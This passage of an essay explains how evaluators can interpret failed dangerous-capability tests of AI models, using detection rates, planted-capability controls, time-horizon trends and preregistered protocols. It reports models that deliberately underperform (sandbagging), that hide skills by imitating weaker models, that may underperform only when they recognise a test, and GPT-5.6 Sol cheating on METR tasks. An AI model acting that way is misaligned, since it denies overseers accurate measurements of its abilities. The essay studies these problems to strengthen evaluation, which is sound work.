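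The alternative is to ask how likely the team was to succeed. Kaur compares the probability that the team reports success if the model has the capability with the probability that it reports success if the model doesn't. If these are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is capable to a ninth of what they were. Kaur calculates that an ordinary set of prompts might need about 4,400 failures to provide as much evidence.

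The 10% matters because skilled attackers can succeed without the model's help. A team of professional hackers may break into a test network mainly through its own ability but credit the model. If the team succeeds 90% of the time with a capable model and 85% with an incapable one, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one failure by the team whose success depends more on the model. Testers chosen to be better than any attacker are especially prone to this problem, and they should be able to show which steps the model did.

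Kaur's approach gives another way to set the budget. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a harmless one, and puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 30%. The regulator should then want evidence that cuts the odds of danger by a factor of at least 43. One failed campaign that cuts them by a factor of 9 isn't enough, but two independent ones would cut them by a factor of 81. With a team that succeeds only half the time against capable models and never against incapable ones, the regulator would need six independent failed campaigns.

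### Planting capabilities for the team to find

These calculations require a measured detection rate. The direct way to get one is to give the team a positive control and see whether the team brings out the capability. Kaur notes that AI developers routinely build such controls but almost never publish how often their tests detect the capability in them.

The simplest control is a stronger model that completes the task in the same scaffold, which shows that the task has a solution and that the tools work. This control isn't available when the model under test is the strongest one. It also doesn't test whether the red team could find a skill that is hard to elicit, because the stronger model's ability is easy to see. To test that, evaluators can plant a capability in a model and hide it.

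In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers then tried to recover the full performance without the password, which they could use afterwards to check how much they had missed.

For tasks with long answers, such as programming or mathematics, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on examples from one subject often recovered performance in others. Poor examples left some of the ability hidden, however many were used. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers without showing it any. That often worked, but not when the locked model almost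 never found a correct answer to reward.

Suppose evaluators give their red team 20 models with planted capabilities, mixed in with ordinary ones, and the team elicits the capability in 18 of them. Its estimated detection rate is 0.9, but with only 20 controls the true rate could easily be lower, and the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 0.72. If the team then fails to elicit the capability from a new model that had a 30% chance of having it before the test, Bayes's theorem gives a new chance of 4.1% using the estimate and 10.7% using the lower bound. A cautious regulator should use 10.7%.

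Narrowing that gap takes many controls. A team would have to find 29 out of 29 planted capabilities to show with 95% confidence that its detection rate is at least 0.9, and 149 out of 149 to show that it is at least 0.98.

The team must also put the same effort into each control as into the real model. Twenty controls at 15 person-months each would take 25 person-years, so evaluators will probably have to measure detection rates for smaller or largely automated campaigns. They can reuse a measurement for several models if the team and its methods stay the same, though it will become less relevant as models change.

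### How well hidden skills have fared

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set two teams against each other. One team at the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed. The other team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify those two by reading transcripts, testing prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one that underperformed and wrongly flagging all three that performed normally.

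The investigators then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models, but they still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on one correct answer to a test question did restore full performance in both models that were deliberately underperforming. It also improved some of the others, so the improvement didn't show which models were underperforming on purpose. This is less of a problem for an inability argument, since evaluators want to know the best a model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier low scores. Training on other tasks, where the models had not been underperforming, didn't help.

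Two recoveries out of two are compatible with a detection rate as low as 22%. Taylor and colleagues say they can't give statistical guarantees because they had only ten models, including those from an easier practice game, and one team of investigators.

Their result does suggest that a red team should spend its budget on better evaluation methods. The underperforming models were hardest to spot when they imitated a real weaker model, and Mahran argues that no test of behaviour alone can detect a good enough imitation. If Mahran is right, giving the model more time or tokens won't expose it, but training it or examining its internals might. A team that can do either should therefore have a higher detection rate than a larger team that can only talk to the model.

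Later researchers have had some success by working with models' internal activity. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) compared a model's internal activity when it was answering honestly and when it was underperforming, then reset a few components to their honest values. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost performance without further training. It worked about as well on models that had learned to underperform through reinforcement learning, but failed on models with a different kind of lock, which disrupts their internal activity again at every step. The method also needs some examples of honest performance, and evaluators may have none for a skill that the model has never displayed.

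### Whether planted capabilities resemble natural ones

A detection rate of 0.9 for planted capabilities is useful only if real hidden capabilities are about as easy to find. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they are. A password is a simple trigger, whereas a natural failure to perform may depend on the context in complicated ways. Their models had recently trained on the hidden task, so the skill was probably easier to elicit than usual. And the models attempted the task even when locked, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point.

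They tested part of this worry with small models on an artificial task. Models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later, but they did unlock, and the amount of data was still small.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that recovering a skill from a model that reveals it easily is little evidence of success on harder cases. They have built models that retain the skill but resist prompting and some kinds of retraining much better than earlier ones. Evaluators should include such controls and report detection rates for easy and hard controls separately. If a team finds all 10 easy controls and 4 of 10 hard ones, the 70% average hides the gap between 100% and 40%.

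Password-locked models have a bigger limitation for agentic tests. They test whether a team can recover an ability that the right prompt would reveal, but most of the large gains on agentic tests came from bigger token budgets, better scaffolds and repairs to the test. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the results may not indicate what a model could do with better tools or further training. A team could be excellent at unlocking these models and still not notice that its agent needs a different way of editing files.

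Evaluators could plant that kind of fault too. They might give the team a capable agent in a scaffold with a missing tool, a misleading instruction or a hidden token limit, and see whether the team fixes the fault. They could also use historical cases, such as Claude Opus 4.5 in the CORE-Bench team's scaffold, where someone later nearly doubled the score. The team would have to be unfamiliar with the case, which would be hard to ensure for famous ones. Using both hidden skills and faulty set-ups should give a more accurate detection rate than using either alone.

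No control can fully settle the matter. Kaur notes that if a model recognises a dangerous-capability test and underperforms only on that test, controls that don't behave this way will make the test look more sensitive than it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests generally can't yet rule out a given harmful capability. Good controls still narrow the dispute, because a critic can ask anyone who discounts the result how the tested model differs from the controls.

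### The same problem in drug trials

Drug regulators have dealt with uninformative failures for decades. If a new drug does no better than a placebo, either it doesn't work or the trial couldn't have shown that it does. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance from the US drug regulator, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Assay sensitivity falls when patients skip their pills or would have recovered anyway. Too low a dose can also reduce it, much as a small token budget can make a capable agent look weak.

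The guidance recommends a trial in which one group receives the new drug, another a placebo and a third a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the trial could detect a working drug and the new one probably failed. If neither beats the placebo, the trial provides little evidence about either. A red-team exercise could copy this design by giving the team the new model, a model known to lack the capability and a model known to have it. Results with the incapable model would show how often the team succeeds through its own skill.

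Erick Turner and Martin Tramèr examine failed antidepressant trials in *Is It Always Unethical to Use a Placebo in a Clinical Trial?* (Stang, Hense and colleagues, 2005), a published debate. They count 92 comparisons between a placebo and an antidepressant at a dose that regulators eventually approved, and 47 of these failed to show that the drug was better. The detection rate was therefore about 49%. If a new antidepressant had a 30% probability of working, one failure at that rate would lower that probability only to about 18%.

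Stang, Hense and Jöckel, who took the other side, replied that trials differ in size, dose and patients, so counting successes is a poor way to judge a drug. They recommended pooling the results with methods that allow for these differences. That is good advice for a drug with dozens of trials, but a regulator with one failed test of a new AI model has nothing to pool and needs to know how often such tests miss a capability the model has.

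Comparing a new drug only with an old one can be misleading too. In 12 antidepressant trials, the new drug did better than an approved one, but in 4 of them neither drug beat the placebo. *A victim of its own progress*, a discussion of migraine trials, warns that even an inert drug can look as good as an established one if the established drug happens to do badly in the trial. Evaluators should likewise run their controls alongside each new model rather than assume that a test that worked last year still works.

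Researchers have often mistaken a failure to find a difference for evidence that there is none. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* describes a review of 88 medical papers from 1992 to 1996 that claimed two treatments were equivalent. In 67% of them, the researchers had declared the treatments equal after failing to find a difference. Only 23% had set a limit on how different the treatments could be and tested whether the difference was within it. A developer makes the same mistake when it announces that a model lacks a capability because the model didn't score significantly better than its predecessor.

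The FDA also noticed that a company has less reason to run a careful trial when it wants to show that two drugs are much the same than when it wants to show that its drug beats a placebo. Sloppiness hides differences between treatments, which helps the company in the first case and hurts it in the second. A developer hoping for a null result on a dangerous-capability test likewise has less reason to be careful. Paying the red team for success gives at least the testers a reason to be careful, and if they are careless anyway, the evaluators will see them miss planted capabilities.

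## Bounds drawn from trends

A single low score can mislead, but evaluators also have scores from dozens of earlier models. If those scores have risen at a fairly steady rate, evaluators can project the trend to the date of their next test and add a margin for better elicitation. This gives an upper estimate of what models will be able to do by then, without assuming that the elicitation was perfect. A model that exceeds the estimate before that date would publicly refute it.

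### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known series is METR's, which measures time horizons at a 50% success rate rather than AISI's 80%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates. After eliciting the model on a development set, it runs the agent six times on each task in the test set. Reviewers check the runs for cheating, and METR checks whether the agent had enough tokens.

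METR fits a curve on which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles. The agent's horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster.

An agent can also succeed at tasks well beyond its horizon. Suppose its horizon is 4 hours and its odds of success halve with each doubling of task length. It then has a 33% chance of completing an 8-hour task and a 9% chance of completing a 40-hour one. Ten independent attempts at the 40-hour task would give it a 61% chance of at least one success. In practice, repeating a task helps less than this. On tasks of about the length of its own horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even so, a horizon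 below 40 hours doesn't show that an agent can't do a 40-hour task.

The horizons have grown quickly. The figures for the two Claude Opus models below come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the one for Mythos Preview from The Decoder, and the two for GPT-5.6 Sol from eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

| Model | When METR published a horizon | 50% time horizon |
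|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, over 270 if it counts as success |

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months. Over the whole series, which goes back to 2019, it was 196.5 days.

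### From a trend to a bound

An evaluator can turn a horizon into an upper bound with three more numbers:

upper bound = measured horizon × elicitation factor × 2^(months to next test ÷ doubling time in months)

The elicitation factor allows for gains the measured model might make with better tools, prompts or training. Evaluators should base it on the gains that extra effort has produced in similar models. The last term allows for newer models that appear before the next test, so someone judging only one finished model can leave it out.

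Suppose the best model has a horizon of 4 hours, and better elicitation might double that. The next test is in six months, and horizons double every four months. Six months is one and a half doublings, which multiply the horizon by 2.8, so the bound is 4 × 2 × 2.8, or about 23 hours. If extra safeguards become necessary at 40 hours, developers can do without them until the next test. But if horizons double every two months, six months brings three doublings, and the bound is 64 hours, which is above that threshold.

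Two people who disagree about the safeguards can now argue about the doubling time. With the other numbers fixed, the bound reaches 40 hours if the doubling time is 2.6 months or less. They can also settle the disagreement by testing sooner, because even with a doubling time of two months, the bound stays below 40 hours for the first four and a half months.

METR reasoned in roughly this way about GPT-5. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation of whether GPT-5, or models that might soon follow it, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR argued that GPT-5's horizon was well short of a dangerous level, even allowing for some further development. METR also had an AI review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the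 measurements weren't misleading.

With an elicitation factor of 2 and a doubling time of four months, the formula gives a bound of 13 hours for February 2026, based on GPT-5's horizon. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 that month was about 12 hours, just under the bound. But that estimate included no margin for better elicitation. If better elicitation could have doubled Opus 4.6's horizon, the bound needed to be about twice as high. A doubling time of two months gives a bound of 37 hours, which would have been high enough and still below 40 hours.

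### Why the slope is easier to trust than the level

Suppose METR's procedure gets only half of the possible horizon out of every model. Every point on its chart is then too low by half, and an elicitation factor of 2 corrects the level. The doubling time is still right, because the same proportional error affects early and late models. Evaluators should therefore test all the models in a series with the same method, or at least with the same care.

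The slope also holds up fairly well under reanalysis. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may come from a few attempts or from a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who failed raised them by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the slope.

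Changing the tasks made more difference. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's older set of tasks and 131 days on the newer set. In the example, that difference moves the bound from 17 hours to 21, which wouldn't change the decision.

A steady past trend may still predict poorly if some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easy stretch may overestimate later growth. An upper bound is safer too high than too low, but one that is too high may lead developers to add safeguards they don't need.

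### Scoring the forecasts

A trend bound answers the objection only if someone later checks it. Cotra checked her own forecast. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she had raised her guess because progress might be speeding up. Seven weeks later, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

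The writer Benjamin Todd did the same for a wider group in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and by Todd's count the two companies had passed that by July.

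These results are a good reason to distrust bounds that rest on a forecaster's central estimate. They are weaker evidence about how often forecasters will be wrong in future, because their errors aren't independent. If progress speeds up in one year, nearly every forecast for that year will be wrong, just as one hidden fault in a scaffold can spoil ten runs.

Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonable arguments that horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5 had reached just over 2 hours. An evaluator who had used those arguments to set an upper bound would have been too cautious, with a bound more than three times GPT-5's horizon, and would have found out within months.

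### When the tests are too easy

METR warns that the tasks used for the table above don't give reliable measurements beyond 16 hours. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. As models approach that limit, a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate a lot. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. With an elicitation factor of 2, a doubling time of four months and a retest in six months, the lower end gives a bound of 30 hours and the upper end gives 373 hours, a range too wide to be of much use to a regulator.

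METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold, and the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. A model that cheats on a task may lack the skill the task is meant to measure, but the cheating doesn't prove that. Counting cheating as failure is therefore the less cautious choice for an upper bound, because it could make the bound too low.

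Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, formally model how limited tests can underestimate an AI model's danger. They estimate how dangerous a model is by the highest level of danger that any test detects. A rate, *r*, measures how sensitive the tests are at each level. If *r* is constant, the chance that the estimate is at least *g* levels too low is e^(−*rg*). If each level is one doubling of the time horizon, the estimate has a 5% chance of being at least one doubling too low at *r* = 3, and a 37% chance at *r* = 1. Where *r* = 0 because nobody has written tasks that hard, the estimate stops rising however much the models improve.

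A saturated test therefore makes the trend look flatter just as models reach the levels that matter most. Evaluators should report a saturated score as "at least 16 hours", as METR did for Mythos Preview, and shouldn't treat it as an exact value when fitting a trend line. Even if the score were exactly 16 hours, an elicitation factor of 2 would raise the bound to 32 hours, and with a doubling time of four months it would pass 40 hours in less than six weeks.

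The only real remedy is longer tasks, which METR has been working on. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### An error that runs through the whole series

If evaluators under-elicit every model by a factor of 7 but allow for only a factor of 2, their bound will be much too low, and the smooth line on the chart won't show the error. Gaps that large do occur, as when larger token budgets raised the strongest models' horizon on AISI's hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Allowing for a factor of 7 puts the bound for the 4-hour model in the example at 79 hours, even with the slower doubling time.

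An error that grows over time is worse, because it also distorts the slope. Suppose the true horizon doubles every four months, and so grows eightfold in a year. If evaluators elicit the full horizon at the start of the year but only half of it at the end, they will see fourfold growth and calculate a doubling time of six months. There is some reason to expect a growing error, since newer models gained more than older ones from extra tokens on hacking tasks. Evaluators can check for it by giving an old model and a new one the same additional help. If the new model gains much more, the measured trend is probably too flat.

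Some critics think extrapolated trends overstate agents' capabilities rather than understate them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR also says that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that agents do worse on messy tasks.

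A bound in benchmark hours is therefore a poor estimate of how much of a researcher's job an AI can do. It can still be useful if the danger threshold is also in benchmark hours. Evaluators would be wrong to set the threshold at 40 hours of messy real work and then compare it with a bound measured on tidy tasks. They also can't apply a bound for software to biology by assuming that the two move together. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, so evaluators need a separate series for each dangerous skill.

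### Sudden jumps

Trends are least useful when a new model departs sharply from them. *Think Fast*, a study of how well models do without writing out their reasoning, used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast their time horizons. Its median forecast was that these could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* then estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra completed nearly all the tasks, but even its lower end is above the 2028 forecast.

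Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, shows how such a jump can make a null result out of date. The network is hardened and has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, but on 1 December 2026 AISI reported that both Astra models had solved it in every completed run. They did so without human help and carried out original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. No model had beaten AISI's small, weakly defended test network until Mythos Preview did in April. AISI says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking.

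The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave the agents extra access at the start. The result doesn't show that either model could have broken in without that access. If GPT-5.6 Sol didn't have the same advantage, the error may also explain part of the difference between the models.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure may have been an accurate measure of that model, but it was no guide to later ones. Evaluators could not have predicted the improvement from a record of passes and failures, because they cannot calculate a doubling time from a series of zero scores. The underlying improvement may have been more gradual, because a modest gain in reliability at each step can take an agent from almost always failing a long attack to usually completing it. Evaluators who want a trend for hacking should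 therefore put a bound on the number of steps completed.

### When the pace itself changes

The formula assumes that the doubling time will stay the same until the next test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

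Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks.

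According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

These estimates lead to very different decisions when applied to the 4-hour model. The table starts from METR's doubling time of 131 days and assumes that growth in time horizons speeds up by the same factor as growth in the index.

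| Pace compared with the earlier trend | Doubling time | Bound after six months, with an elicitation factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 4.3 months | 21 hours |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 3.1 months | 31 hours |
| 1.9 times (Anthropic) | 2.3 months | 50 hours |
| 2.8 times (top of the interval for Anthropic) | 1.5 months | 120 hours |

The 40-hour threshold falls between the estimate for all developers and the estimate for Anthropic alone, so a regulator who wanted to restrict models could choose one estimate and a developer who wanted to avoid restrictions could choose the other. They need to agree on which models belong in the trend before they see the results. For a decision about Anthropic's next model, Anthropic's own pace seems more relevant.

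The assumption behind the table is also doubtful. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of warming. Progress that is twice as fast on one scale may be only slightly faster on another. This problem affects a bound in hours less than a general claim about the "rate of progress", because later tests can check the predicted hours directly.

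The bound also depends on whether progress has sped up permanently or jumped once. A jump raises the bound by a fixed factor, while a faster pace raises it further with every month that evaluators wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump at Mythos could explain the public models alone, but not Anthropic's internal models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so an outside regulator would have to set its bound without seeing the full trend.

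### Observing and expecting

One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary safety policy, depends on this kind of estimate. Anthropic treats AI progress as dramatically accelerated if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" double the rate of progress, and if it is plausible that automated research is substantially responsible. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of normal progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied a combined measure of computation and efficiency by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

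It was hard to tell whether Anthropic had observed such a doubling. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that a private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

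In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

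The word "expect" makes the rule more cautious. A company that had to observe a doubling could wait for certainty while its models kept improving, because no available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. It could also choose whichever analysis gave a figure below 2. A company that acts on what it expects can prepare its safeguards before it needs them.

Counting expected progress also makes the rule harder to refute. If only observed progress counted, a year of ordinary progress would show that the threshold hadn't been met. Under the actual wording, Anthropic could reply that it still expected the doubling to come. The policy specifies how much progress counts as double, but sets no date by which expected progress has to appear. The requirement that automation be a "plausible" cause is weaker still, since many explanations remain plausible for years. Anthropic is applying the rule to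 itself, so this is hardly an abuse of power, though telling investors about rapid progress isn't clearly against its interests. A regulator using the same wording could keep a restriction in place through any number of years in which the expected progress failed to appear.

Adding a date would fix most of this without making the rule less cautious. Every trend bound already includes an expectation, because someone has to assume a doubling time. "No model will have a horizon above 23 hours before June" is also an expectation, and a model that reached 30 hours in May would refute it.

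## Stating in advance which results would reassure

Before testing a model, evaluators can write down which scores would make them less worried, which would make them more worried, and which would be inconclusive. If the score then falls in the reassuring range, they have to accept it or show what went wrong. Forecasters, similarly, can be held to a forecast only if they wrote down the number and the date beforehand.

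This reply comes closest to what the critics want, because they complain that evaluators never say what would satisfy them. Writing the criteria down also takes very little effort, but AI companies rarely do it. Anthropic used to do it for its own models but has largely stopped.

### Preregistration and if-then commitments

Many researchers in medicine and psychology preregister their studies by publishing the hypothesis, the main measurement and the planned analysis before they collect any data. Suppose a researcher tests a useless drug on 20 unrelated measures of health, and each has a 5% chance of improving by luck. The chance that at least one improves is 64%, so a researcher who picks the main measure afterwards can usually report a success. A researcher who preregisters can still look at the other 19 measures, but readers can see which one the researcher planned to use.

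Evaluators have similar freedom in how they score a test. A 2025 review of AI companies' safety reports noted that Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research skills rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow the model several attempts. Either method is defensible. DeepMind's change was hardly self-serving, since it made the model look more capable, but a company that sees both scores before choosing a method can pick the one that supports the conclusion it wants.

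AI policy has a related idea, the if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on such commitments.

An if-then commitment requires a developer to act if a model has a certain capability, but someone still has to decide whether the model has it. Anthropic had a numerical rule for deciding this for Claude 3. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance by the think tank IAPS, describes the rule for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. A model would cross the line if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, and it passed a task by succeeding in at least one attempt in ten. IAPS objected that this line was hard to translate into a level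 of societal risk. That is a fair criticism of where Anthropic drew the line, but anyone could still check whether a model had crossed it.

### Declaring the assumptions

A score also depends on assumptions that a pass mark leaves out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators make developers publish these assumptions and defend them to independent experts. For a test of an existing model, they list three:

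- The evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the dangerous task.
- The evaluators' elicitation was adequate.

Forecasts about future models require further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear early enough for evaluators to catch them before the dangerous skill emerges.

Such a list makes arguments about null results more specific. Suppose an agent fails to break into a simulated network. A critic might point out that the agent could have got the same files by phoning an employee and pretending to be from the IT department. The critic is disputing the assumption about proxy tasks, and no improvement to the scaffold would answer that objection.

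Critics would still see a serious weakness in the proposal. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to be able to halt development if a developer hasn't adequately justified its assumptions, but they think nobody can currently justify several of those assumptions. They accept that evaluators may be able to show adequate elicitation for misuse by criminals. For a model acting on its own, however, evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could show that they had done so. A regulator applying the proposal today could therefore halt almost any advanced model, whatever it scored. To answer the objection, the rules also have to define what would count as an adequate justification.

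### A protocol step by step

The developer and whoever will judge the result can agree on a short document before the test and leave a copy with a third party. It needs eight parts:

1. State the claim and the threshold: who might do what with the model's help, and how good the model would have to be. The claim shouldn't go further than the measurement. The biochemist Steph Batalis gives an example in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026): a model that can find errors added to published laboratory protocols can't necessarily help someone whose experiment has failed.
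2. Fix the elicitation effort, including tokens, scaffolds and staff time.
3. Name a positive control and the score it must reach in the same set-up. If the control falls short, a low score for the new model settles nothing.
4. Divide all the possible scores into reassuring, worrying and inconclusive ones.
5. Name the test that will follow an inconclusive result. It should use a different team and scaffold, so that it doesn't repeat a hidden fault.
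6. Limit how many times anyone can send a result back for more testing.
7. Set an expiry date. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for instance, called for a new assessment once six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated, or sooner if a model became notably more capable.
8. Require anyone who rejects a result to name a defect that somebody can test, and to say how repairing it should change the score. Developers who reject a worrying result have to meet the same standard as officials who reject a reassuring one.

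### The protocol with numbers

Suppose a developer and a regulator worry that a gang might use a new model to break into company networks. They agree that the model would be dangerous if it could break into 30% of networks of a certain type. A team will test it on 100 simulated networks, with one attempt at each. Gains on similar models suggest that better elicitation might raise the success rate by as much as ten percentage points, so the developer and regulator will be reassured only if they can be confident that the model's success rate in the team's set-up is below 20%.

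As a control, they choose an older model that broke into 60% of such networks in another team's tests. To pass the check, it must break into at least 50 of the 100 networks. A sound set-up will pass about 98% of the time, and one that halves the control's success rate will almost never pass.

They then decide that up to 12 successes will count as reassuring, 13 to 39 as inconclusive, and 40 or more as worrying. They allow one further test after an inconclusive result. The table shows how often models of different ability would get a reassuring score.

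| Model's true success rate in this set-up | Chance of a reassuring score on one test | Chance of one within two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 80% | 96% |
| 15% | 25% | 43% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 5% |

A model that is clearly too weak to be dangerous will therefore almost certainly pass, although critics say this can never happen. The cut-off for worry is high because the parties want few false alarms. A model with a true rate of 30% would reach 40 successes only about 2% of the time. A regulator who is more worried about missing a dangerous model could ask for a lower cut-off, but must do so before the test.

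The limit on further tests protects both the developer and the regulator. Without it, the developer could keep retesting until it got a score it liked, and a model with a true rate of 20% would have a 40% chance of getting a reassuring score within 20 tests. The regulator could also keep sending results back, so that the model might never get a verdict.

Here are four ways the test could turn out:

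| New model's successes | Control's successes | Verdict | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57 | reassuring | the verdict stands until it expires |
| 24 | 55 | inconclusive | another team runs the named follow-up test |
| 46 | 58 | worrying | the developer adds the agreed safeguards |
| 4 | 31 | inconclusive | the team repairs the set-up and uses the one further test |

With 8 successes out of 100, the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is about 14%. Adding ten points for better elicitation gives 24%, still below the dangerous level. A critic can't reject this result by saying somebody may build a better scaffold, because the ten points already allow for that. Anyone who thought the allowance too small should have said so before the test. But if the critic finds in the transcripts that the agent's command line crashed in six of the failed runs, the team has to repair it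 and repeat those runs, because six more successes would have raised the score to 14, which is inconclusive.

The developer of the model with 46 successes can use the same rule. If it claims that the agent cheated by finding passwords in a file the team left behind by mistake, and the logs confirm this for seven networks, the score falls to 39, which is inconclusive.

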